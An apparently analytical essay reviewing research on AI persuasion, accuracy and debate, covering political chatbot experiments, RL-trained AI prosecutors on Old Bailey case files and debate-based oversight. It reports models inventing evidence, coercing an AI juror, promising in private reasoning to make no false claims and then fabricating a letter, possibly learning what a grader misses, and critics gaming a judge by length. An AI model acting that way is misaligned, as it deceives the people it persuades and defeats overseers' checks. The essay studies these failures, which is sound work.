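The 170 tables in the study's supplement give results by model, prompt, training method and personalisation, but not by issue or political direction. Hackenburg and colleagues have published aggregated data, their analysis code and the full list of positions, but have withheld the conversations to protect participants' privacy.

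Anyone who can match the accuracy scores to the positions should be able to break the results down by strength of evidence. Each of the 697 positions had only about 100 persuasive conversations, spread over many models and prompts, which is too few to draw a separate frontier for each position. But researchers could ask experts how well the evidence supports each policy's factual premises, without asking whether the policy is a good idea, and then compare the best- and worst-supported groups. If support matters, the facts-and-evidence prompt should lower accuracy less in the best-supported group.

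The ten polling positions allow a more detailed test, with about 2,200 conversations on each. They include expanding high-speed rail, lifting the two-child limit on benefits and letting police use live facial recognition. However, the chatbots argued only one side of each issue, so even these data can't show whether the opposing case would have been less accurate.

### Arguing for a candidate

The *Nature* experiments did assign chatbots to opposing sides. For *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant discussed the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a three-round conversation with an AI campaigning for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers prompted the AI to be polite and fact-based and didn't give it permission to lie.

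Participants were told that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants in both studies therefore had less reason than usual to wonder what the AI was leaving out, so they were more like the trusting listener in the 20-fact model than the suspicious one.

The conversations moved preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale that ran from Harris to Trump. Among participants who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. About a third of the effect on preferences remained roughly six weeks later. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

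Effects were much larger in two national elections in 2025. In Canada, the AIs campaigned for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Among people who initially favoured someone else, the share who said they would vote for the AI's candidate rose by about 10 percentage points after the conversation. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The American AI may also have sent mixed messages, because it had to win over the other candidate's supporters while discouraging them from voting.

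The largest effects were on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, about 10 to 23 points depending on how people felt beforehand. Only 501 people took part, so the estimates for smaller groups are rough. The AIs arguing for and against the measure both made largely accurate claims. An informed person could reasonably have voted either way, and the AIs seem to have found enough true material to argue persuasively for each side. An advocate doesn't have to choose between accuracy and persuasion just because a position is contested.

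In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also changed the AI's instructions to test what made it persuasive. Telling it not to use facts or evidence significantly reduced its effect in both countries. In Poland, telling it not to tailor its arguments to the participant made no significant difference, nor did removing all the advice on how to persuade.

When barred from using facts, the AI fell back on stories and metaphors. One sample message compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a skilled gardener. A referee objected that the prompt was "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned reasoning and critical thinking. Lin and colleagues replied that the AI still produced meaningful arguments, but their analysis shows that it did much less to anticipate objections or get people to think. Some of the drop in persuasion may therefore have come from the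 loss of arguments rather than facts.

### Why claims for right-wing candidates were less accurate

The AI arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Harris. The AIs arguing for Poilievre and Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidates in Canada and Poland, were also less accurate than those arguing for their opponents. The less accurate AIs were no more persuasive. The pro-Trump AI's effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than the pro-Harris AI's, which is further evidence that false claims add little to persuasiveness.

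Lin and colleagues assigned the candidates at random, so both AIs talked to similar people about a similar range of subjects. That leaves at least three explanations for the gap. The AI supporting the right-wing candidate may have had less good evidence for the claims it needed to make. It may have learned unreliable arguments from its training text, even though better ones were available. Or the fact-checking may have been stricter on right-wing claims. All three can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

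| Test | Less evidence | Unreliable training text | Biased fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each AI a vetted list of facts for its side | The right-wing AI has fewer to use | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains, because the checker marks down sound claims |
| Have left- and right-wing experts rate the same claims | Both groups see the gap | Both groups see the gap | The groups disagree about the gap |
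| Require every claim to be accurate | The right-wing AI becomes less persuasive | It loses little, because it can use better facts | It has to drop some true claims |

Nobody has run all these tests, but Lin and colleagues' checks rule out some simpler accounts. At a referee's request, they had 12 different models write opening messages for both candidates. The models varied a lot in accuracy, but all of them were less accurate when arguing for Trump, so one company's training can't explain the gap. This result doesn't separate the first two explanations, however, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If Trump's supporters have posted more false claims online than Harris's, most models will have learned from them, whether or not there was a better case to make for him.

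The results from Canada and Poland make it less likely that the gap is due to something specific to Trump. But three elections aren't enough evidence that it applies to right-wing positions in general, since each compares only two candidates. The results on psychedelics don't resolve the question either, because support for legalisation doesn't divide neatly between left and right.

Bias in the fact-checking is the hardest explanation to assess. Lin and colleagues had both Perplexity, an AI search engine, and a politically balanced group of people rate the claims. Balancing the group helps keep the raters' own politics from creating a gap, but it helps less if the news sites and reference works that people and search engines consult lean one way.

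A good correlation between human and machine ratings wouldn't rule out bias. If the machine took 5 points off every right-wing claim, it would still rank most claims in nearly the same order as a fair human would, so the correlation would stay high. To find political bias, researchers would need to compare the human and machine ratings separately for each side. The professional fact-checkers in the British study also differed among themselves. Their accuracy ratings had a correlation of only 0.67 with each other, compared with 0.84 between their average and the machine's rating.

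Two of Lin and colleagues' examples show where bias could enter. The pro-Harris AI said Harris was unwaveringly committed to issues such as healthcare and immigration reform. Perplexity rated this inaccurate because she had changed position on several of them, which anyone can check. The pro-Trump AI said Trump had shown competence through tax reforms and a focus on jobs that led to strong growth. Perplexity rated this inaccurate too, because it relied on a "biased selection of facts" and left out how much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years.

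The objection to the claim about Trump may be fair, but it concerns what the AI left out and what caused the growth. A checker that penalises omissions measures something closer to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. If it penalised one side's omissions more often, it would create a gap in claim-level accuracy even if both sides got equally many facts right. One referee raised a related problem, asking whether the statement that Trump managed the COVID response effectively is a factual claim at all. Lin and colleagues answered that such claims rest on factual ones, which were inaccurate "or at least could be interpreted as such".

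Judgements like these can't easily explain the whole gap. In the American experiment, conversations about policy were more accurate than those about the candidates' personal qualities, which one would expect to involve more opinion. In Canada and Poland, everyone discussed policy, and the AIs arguing for the right-wing candidates were still less accurate. But claims about what a policy has achieved can also involve disputed causes and missing context, so the comparison would be more convincing if it separated factual errors from these disputes.

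### What accuracy can require of a campaigner

"Vote for Harris" is advice, so it isn't true or false. Two voters can agree on every fact about an election and choose different candidates because one cares more about taxes and the other about abortion. But the reasons for the advice usually include factual claims. The argument that Trump's economic record shows his competence assumes that the economy grew and that his policies were responsible. Official statistics can show whether it grew. Economists can study the cause, though they may not agree on it. Whether a good economic record amounts to competence depends partly on what a voter wants from a president.

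A truth constraint can require a campaigning AI to get the statistics right, to be no more confident about causes than the evidence allows, and not to present its own judgement as established fact. A stricter version could also require it to mention anything that would substantially change how a voter understood its other claims, such as when a period of growth began. Someone would then have to decide which omissions matter, and supporters of opposing candidates would often disagree. Neither the constraint nor a score for how well the evidence supports each premise would show which candidate deserves to win.

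An AI that must be truthful should behave differently when campaigning for a candidate than when promoting a conspiracy theory. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. In an election between two serious candidates, neither side is the correct one, so the AI can keep campaigning for its candidate and leave out claims it can't support. This could weaken the case for one candidate more than the other. If the AI uses inaccurate claims only because it has learned to make them, it can replace them with accurate ones. If there are no accurate claims to replace them, it will have to say less or rely more on values.

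The instruction to be fact-based only loosely constrained the AI to be accurate. Lin and colleagues first described it as an instruction to be accurate, but changed the wording during peer review because "fact-based" was more precise. An AI can cite many facts, get some of them wrong, and still follow the instruction.

An AI can also avoid factual errors by appealing to values and making hardly any factual claims. The political experiments suggest that this is less persuasive than using evidence, at least as current models do it. The AIs in the Canadian and Polish experiments were less persuasive without facts. In Britain, chatbots told to appeal to the user's moral values were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to be persuasive.

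## Training an AI prosecutor on fixed case files

In the political experiments, a low accuracy score could mean that the AI had made something up or that the fact-checker was biased. A closed file of evidence removes much of this doubt, because anyone can check what an advocate says against the file. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained AI prosecutors on such files, made from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

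The prosecutor always argues that the defendant is guilty. It makes three speeches of about 500 words, and after each one an AI juror replies and gives a probability of guilt, which the prosecutor sees before speaking again. There is no defence lawyer, though the juror gets a short summary of the case. The prosecutor is told to reveal evidence strategically and to be honest about it. The juror is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but that whatever it reveals is true.

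The case files come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). Cheng, Shen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each transcript into items of evidence and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each item supports the prosecution and the defence.

Some of these cases are much stronger than others. A watchman testified that he caught John Austin carrying a bed, a bolster and a blanket, and the owner identified them as hers. The case against George Gowens, accused in 1800 of tearing a banknote from Ann Griffiths's hand, was far weaker. A neighbour saw Gowens knock her down but didn't know what the paper in her hand was. An officer said that she first asked for a warrant over the beating, and the next day mentioned a lost note. The jury acquitted Gowens. Position-level support therefore varies between files, whereas nearly all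 the conspiracy theories had very little.

### Counting inventions

Another AI, the auditor, counts the inventions. It compares the speeches with the numbered items in the file and lists every specific fact that isn't in the file, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date. Inferences and exaggerations don't count, and the auditor must leave out doubtful cases, so the count is conservative.

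This metric shows whether a claim is in the file, not whether it is true, so a real detail that Gemini left out of the file would count as an invention. But many of the inventions can't have come from any transcript. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, for example, one trained prosecutor cited a pub's surveillance video.

Wei and colleagues call 11 strategies misaligned. Four are distortive: inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, presenting rumours as evidence and making false promises. The other seven are coercive, and include making threats, misstating the burden of proof and telling the juror what probability to report.

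### Rewarding the juror's change of mind

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The first reward was

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where belief is the juror's probability of guilt, from 0 to 1, and the format score is for setting out the response correctly. Honesty doesn't affect the reward. The same was true of the reward that Cheng and You used. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, combine the listener's decision, changes in the listener's belief and a judge's score for strategy, again with no penalty for dishonesty.

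Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. Training raised the average belief shift of a sceptical juror, who starts out 10% sure of guilt, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B. Inventions rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

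A shift of 0.86 from 0.10 means the juror ended up 96% sure of guilt on average. Since no belief can exceed 100%, the juror must have thought the defendant was probably guilty at the end of more than nine in ten games. Bayes' rule implies that a juror who is convinced in almost every game learns almost nothing about the defendant's guilt from being convinced.

Training for persuasion reduced accuracy much less in the British political experiments, where the reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot had already written. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so the model can develop habits that were rare before training. The two studies also measured accuracy differently, so they are only loosely comparable.

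### Where the inventions came from

By the end of training, the 4B model invented evidence in nearly all games against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% against a neutral juror, whose starting belief was 50%. This fits the 20-fact model, in which an advocate gains more from inventing evidence when the listener starts out doubtful. However, the sceptical juror was also instructed to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence", so the starting belief wasn't the only difference.

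The prosecutor also learned from the juror's replies what to invent. After the first speech about the stolen clothes, the juror was 45% sure of guilt and pointed out that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next speech, the prosecutor invented a note in the defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The juror had been told that all the evidence was true and had no reason to doubt the note, so inventing evidence was probably more rewarding in these experiments than it would be with a wary listener.

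The prosecutors also invented evidence when the juror was already convinced. Thomas Stone, accused of forging two bills, had written in a letter that they were "not genuine". The juror was already 92% sure of his guilt when the prosecutor invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a confession under oath. The first reward doesn't penalize inventing evidence, so even a prosecutor with a good case has no reason to stop. Researchers have to penalize it to find out whether good evidence makes it easier to stay accurate.

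A model may keep inventing facts even when it can recognise that they are invented. Wei and colleagues took claims that the prosecutors had invented and asked the same models whether each was an accurate fact about the case. The models got worse at this as training went on, and did worse when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it, so some of the inventions were probably mistakes and not lies. Training the models to recognise inventions made them nearly perfect at it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies. They were still rewarded for changing the juror's mind, and that apparently mattered more.

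Before training, a prompt that defined all the forbidden strategies reduced their use by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model, but the benefit faded once training began. In one assault case, the prosecutor wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then told the juror about a threatening letter that wasn't in the file.

### Adding a penalty

The second reward subtracts 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditor finds:

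reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

This training penalty is a truth constraint, although it also covers coercion. All the models in the table had the prompt that defined the forbidden strategies. Some had also first learned from example speeches without misaligned strategies, written by GPT-5.4-mini, a larger OpenAI model. The figures are percentage changes over 200 training steps with the sceptical juror.

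| Model | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The prosecutors became more persuasive while using far fewer misaligned strategies, so the untrained models must have been well below the persuasion–accuracy frontier and could have argued better from the evidence they had. But the penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Without it, the belief shift grew by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B, though those runs used a prompt that didn't list the forbidden strategies.

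The example speeches helped most when combined with the penalty. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini argue 200 of the training cases and kept only the speeches in which the auditor found nothing wrong, which left 614 games. This filter may have favoured strong cases, where a prosecutor can do well without misaligned strategies. If so, the examples taught the models much more about arguing strong cases honestly than about handling weak ones.

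Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion was harder to remove. One likely reason is that a prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to believe without replacing it with anything. An invented confession is harder to give up because the file often contains nothing nearly as convincing.

### What a flat penalty teaches

The penalty is the same for every case, but the temptation to invent isn't. Suppose that an honest prosecutor can shift the juror's belief by 0.70 in a strong case and by 0.20 in a weak one. Suppose also that inventing evidence brings the shift to 0.86 in both, which is the average that the models reached without a penalty. Leaving out the format score, the rewards are:

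| | Strong case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Inventing, no penalty | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Inventing, with penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without the penalty, a prosecutor does better by inventing in both cases. The penalty makes honesty the better strategy in the strong case but not in the weak one. On these numbers, a prosecutor subject to the penalty gains by inventing whenever the shift from arguing honestly would be below 0.56. The penalty would have to exceed 0.66 to deter inventing in the weak case.

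The training method sharpens this contrast because it compares several attempts at the same case. An honest speech in a weak case is compared with dishonest speeches about the same defendant, not with speeches in strong cases.

The penalty also applies once per kind of strategy, not once per claim. The first invention incurs a penalty of 0.3, and the next five add nothing to it. A prosecutor that invents one claim therefore has no incentive to avoid inventing more, so the penalty could reduce the number of games with inventions without reducing the number of inventions in the games that still have them.

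A model trained on a mixture of strong and weak cases could respond to this penalty by inventing less. It could also switch to distorting real evidence, which is harder to detect. If the auditor caught distortion only half the time, the expected penalty would be 0.15 instead of 0.3. Or the model could argue weak cases honestly and accept a low reward for them.

Misaligned strategies became rarer overall, and distortion outlasted coercion. The results don't show whether prosecutors switched from inventing evidence to distorting it, because both count as distortive. The smaller average gain in belief could mean that prosecutors accepted low rewards in weak cases, or that they were slightly less persuasive in every case.

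Prosecutors can also leave evidence out without being penalised, because none of the 11 misaligned strategies covers omission. The permitted strategies include emphasising the favourable side of the information. Wei and colleagues published two speeches from the stolen clothes case by a prosecutor trained with the penalty. The prosecutor described how a constable found the clothes under a bed in a back room, and how the defendants had denied seeing the bag. It never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. The defendants may well have been guilty, but the juror went from 10% to 82% sure of their guilt over the two speeches without hearing about the testimony that most helped the defence.

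This selective use of evidence is easy to measure with a fixed file. The auditor already records which items each speech uses, and the dataset includes a rating of how much each item helps the defence. Researchers could calculate what share of the defence's evidence a prosecutor leaves out and whether the penalty increases it, but Wei and colleagues don't report this.

### Sorting the cases by strength

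Wei and colleagues did take the strength of each case into account, but only to remove its influence. They wanted to know which strategies went with a high final belief, and analysed 8,800 games on the 100 test cases. A strong case tends to end in a high belief whatever the prosecutor does, which could make a useless strategy look effective. They therefore calculated

adjusted belief = final belief − effect of model and prompt − effect of case

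and made the same adjustment to the record of which strategies each speech used. After this, inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most closely associated with a high belief. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with one.

This was a sensible way to answer their question, but it doesn't show whether a strategy's effect depends on the strength of the case. The adjustment removes the difference in average belief between strong and weak cases, and each strategy then gets a single correlation across all cases. If inventing evidence added 5 points of belief in strong cases and 50 in weak ones, the published correlation would blend the two effects.

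Neither Wei and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report how persuasion varied with the verdict or the strength of the case, so the analysis below is a proposal. Most of the data it needs already exist.

The first step would be to rate the strength of each case. The real verdicts are one possible measure, and Cheng and colleagues extracted verdicts and ratings of the evidence for 56,623 cases. But a verdict can reflect mercy as well as evidence. For example, the court valued the bedding Austin was carrying at 39 shillings, just under the threshold for a capital offence.

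Gemini's ratings of each item are another, if rough, option. When 35 people reviewed its ratings for 435 items, they made changes to 229 of the items. The correlation between the original and revised ratings was 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence, even though the reviewers started from Gemini's numbers. Ratings this noisy could separate the strongest third of cases from the weakest third, but could not rank individual cases precisely.

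The best way to measure how strongly a case file supports guilt may be to give the whole file to an AI juror, with no prosecutor, and ask for a probability of guilt. This comes closest to a direct measure, and AI jurors do respond to evidence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 saw the evidence in three equal parts, with no advocate speaking. It voted to convict in 87% of cases after seeing the most incriminating part first, and in 22% after seeing the least incriminating part first. The model that rates the cases should differ from the juror used in training, so that the two don't share the same mistakes.

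The second step would be to repeat the analysis separately for strong and weak cases. The 8,800 games average 88 per case, enough for a first look at whether inventing helps more when the evidence is poor. The third would be to train prosecutors with several sizes of penalty for inventing and plot belief shift against the number of inventions for each group of cases. If the strength of the evidence affects how much persuasiveness prosecutors lose by staying accurate, those in strong cases should stay nearly as persuasive when they stop inventing, while those in weak cases should lose most of their persuasiveness. If both groups lost about the same amount, the loss would have to come from something else, such as the vividness of invented testimony.

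If honest argument already makes a juror 90% sure, inventing evidence can add at most 10 points. That limit alone would make the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy look smaller in strong cases. Converting probabilities to odds would help, as would comparing how persuasive each group of prosecutors is when it invents nothing.

Strong and weak cases may also differ in other ways, such as the type of crime. To control for this, researchers could delete the most incriminating items from a strong file and rerun the trial with the same defendant and charge. In the stolen clothes case, they could delete the discovery of the clothes under the bed and see whether a prosecutor trained with the penalty invented a replacement, relied more heavily on the remaining evidence or let the juror acquit.

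The house-selling test is a simpler version that needs no ratings. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the scenario states which of five features, such as a garage, the house has. Of the 211 scenarios, 80 have one true feature, 80 have two, 40 have three, 10 have four and one has all five. Wei and colleagues used them only to see whether habits from the courtroom carried over. Sorting them by the number of true features would test the 20-fact model's prediction that accuracy falls once an advocate runs out of true things to say.

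### Small models and an AI juror

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are very small by current standards. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, but it is also a small model. A more capable prosecutor might find a better honest case in the same file, but it might also leave things out more skilfully. On measures of persuasion and misaligned strategies, the best small models trained with the penalty were comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, so larger models may face a similar trade-off even without this training.

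The trade-offs were also similar when Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company, which makes it less likely that the prosecutors had merely learned one juror's quirks. But both jurors were AI systems told to trust the evidence. A human juror would probably object to a surveillance video in a trial held before 1914, so a prosecutor trained on human jurors might learn to invent less, or to invent more plausibly.

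Another weakness is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played both the juror and the auditor. Unlike the juror, the auditor sees the evidence file, so it should easily catch a made-up witness even if the juror is convinced. A subtle misreading of a real item is more likely to get past both. The prosecutors also had 200 training steps to learn what this auditor misses, and the same auditor then measured their improvement. The fall of 55–72% may therefore overstate how much their behaviour changed.

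Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of them. The sample included prosecutors partway through training with the penalty, but none of the prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, which invented the most. The students also saw the auditor's verdict before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The improvement would be more convincing if reviewers who hadn't seen the verdicts, or an auditor that had played no part in the training, also found it.

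## Debates in which one side is assigned the wrong answer

The AI prosecutor in the stolen clothes case could leave out the wife's testimony because no defence lawyer was there to bring it up. Leaving out evidence is riskier when an opponent can point it out. If one of Zohner's classmates had pointed out that dihydrogen monoxide is water, the class would probably have voted against the ban.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks one. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie" (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025). Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues alone for an assigned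 answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Consultancy closely resembles the quiz experiments with a single persuader.

In the 20-fact model, a trusting listener who hears only the 8 facts for the false answer ends up 96% sure of it. If an opponent then presents the 12 facts for the true answer, the listener ends up 84% sure of the true answer, just like someone who has seen all the evidence. This result is more optimistic than Milgrom and Roberts's finding that a rival generally isn't enough for an unsophisticated listener, because the model assumes that both sides have time to present everything. If each side had time for only five facts, both could usually fill that time, and the listener would stay at 50%. A short debate helps only if some facts are much stronger than others, or if a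 debater can show that the other side's facts don't mean what they seem to.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
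|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so judges read about the same amount in both formats. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opposing debater has every reason to supply them. Similarly, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in an earlier experiment with human consultants to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

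Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by having them write several versions of each argument and picking the most convincing. This helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, whereas it helped consultants, who argue without an opponent, more when they argued for the wrong one. The researchers also rated 20 debaters by their wins and losses, as in chess. Debaters rated higher when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the most persuasive debaters. Greater skill may therefore increase the advantage of arguing for the right answer when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

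Part of this advantage may have come from the quotations. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This check exposes invented passages, but a debater can still choose misleading passages and make false claims about what they mean.

Khan and colleagues used AI judges to test how much the quotations mattered. When the AIs could argue but not quote, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. When the AIs could only quote, judges were more accurate than when they saw quotations and arguments together. The side with the right answer therefore benefited from real evidence but lost some of that advantage when both sides were free to interpret it.

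In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate was little or no better than having them answer alone. Debaters again did better when assigned the right answer, but on these questions that advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill. The growth that Khan and colleagues found may depend on debaters having evidence that the judge can't see at first but can trust once a debater presents it.

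### Claims people already disagree about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong opinions than an unfamiliar science fiction story. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated a claim, and in another 448 a single copy argued for an assigned side. The AIs had relevant sources to cite, and participants could ask the AIs questions.

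Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final difference in accuracy between the two methods was about 15 points among participants with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The next table, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' results, shows how often participants gave up their original answer when an AI argued against it, either alone or in a debate. Unlike these averages, it shows whether an opponent weakens wrong answers more than right ones.

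| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, arguing against the participant's answer | 75% | 51% |
| Two AIs debating | 45% | 15% |

Arguments for both right and wrong answers persuaded fewer participants in a debate than when an AI argued alone, because a second AI always defended the participant's original answer. But the success rate fell by 70% for wrong answers, compared with 40% for right ones. Using Bayes' rule again, if the AI's answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, an argument that changes the participant's mind should raise that to 60% when the AI argues alone and 75% when it has an opponent.

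The truth advantage grew much less in percentage points, from 24 to 30, so the size of the benefit depends on how it is measured. The figures are also rough because each participant judged several claims.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text and no system for verifying quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a return to that level.

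AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from good arguments but could still be misled by bad ones.

Carro and colleagues also saw signs that wrong answers can be more persuasive when AI judges discuss a debate afterwards, but the pattern reversed when the judges were different models. Some judges were given a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of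 the time, so wrong answers had no general advantage. The result for Claude may partly reflect how closely it followed the belief in its prompt.

### What the debaters themselves believe

The right answer in most of these debates was usually the one the AI would have given, as in the quiz experiments. To separate truth from the model's own opinion, Kenton and colleagues looked at AI consultants arguing for the answer they would have chosen. AI judges found them about as convincing when that answer was wrong as when it was right.

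When a second AI argued against the model's chosen answer, judges became much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its correct ones. Some of the wrong answers were probably to questions that were also hard for the judge, which would make them easier to defend. Even so, being right gave an AI little advantage when it argued alone for its own answer, and adding an opponent restored some of that advantage.

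In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues measured debaters' beliefs about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each of four models 300 questions, five times each, took the model's most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the questions to see whether the answer changed. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

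They had four main findings:

- When models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view for the one they expected the judge to hold.
- When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.
- Models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view.
- Arguments against a model's own view nevertheless got higher ratings for quality.

GPT-5 produced the ratings by comparing pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for each side. It rated the arguments against that model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce a more elaborate case, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

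The better-rated arguments may have lost because the judge shared the debaters' views. One dilemma was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and most models would surely give the same answer. The debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials on a question, regardless of which models were arguing. If it already agreed with the debaters, their success in defending their own views doesn't show that models argue better for what they believe. Models also did better with their own views in consultancy, where they have no opponent, so rebuttals can't be the whole explanation.

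### Arguments too complicated to refute

Debate may stop working if a false case is too complicated for the opponent to refute. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge with time to check five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to it, so the judge needs to check only that step. But an opponent who can't find it can only say there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

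The best reply so far is *prover–estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the mistake. In the example, if each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance, so a long argument doesn't win just because nobody can refute a particular step.

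However, if each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 90% chance. A tiny error in the estimates could therefore reverse the verdict. The method's mathematical guarantee applies only when the honest side has an argument less sensitive to such errors, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which one AI solves a programming problem or logic puzzle and another says whether the solution is right. Neither has to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison avoids consultancy's built-in handicap. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often. Almost all the benefit came from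 the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it recognised wrong solutions no better than the judge did. The judges also checked the solutions less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. An opponent is therefore useful only if it notices something the judge would have missed and the judge then checks that point.

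Training can also teach critics to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticism. Limiting criticism to 150 words solved this. The judge's ability to recognise correct solutions then stayed about the same throughout training, whereas without a critic it declined steadily as the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. But the limit also left critics less room to explain complicated mistakes, which are the ones a judge most needs explained.

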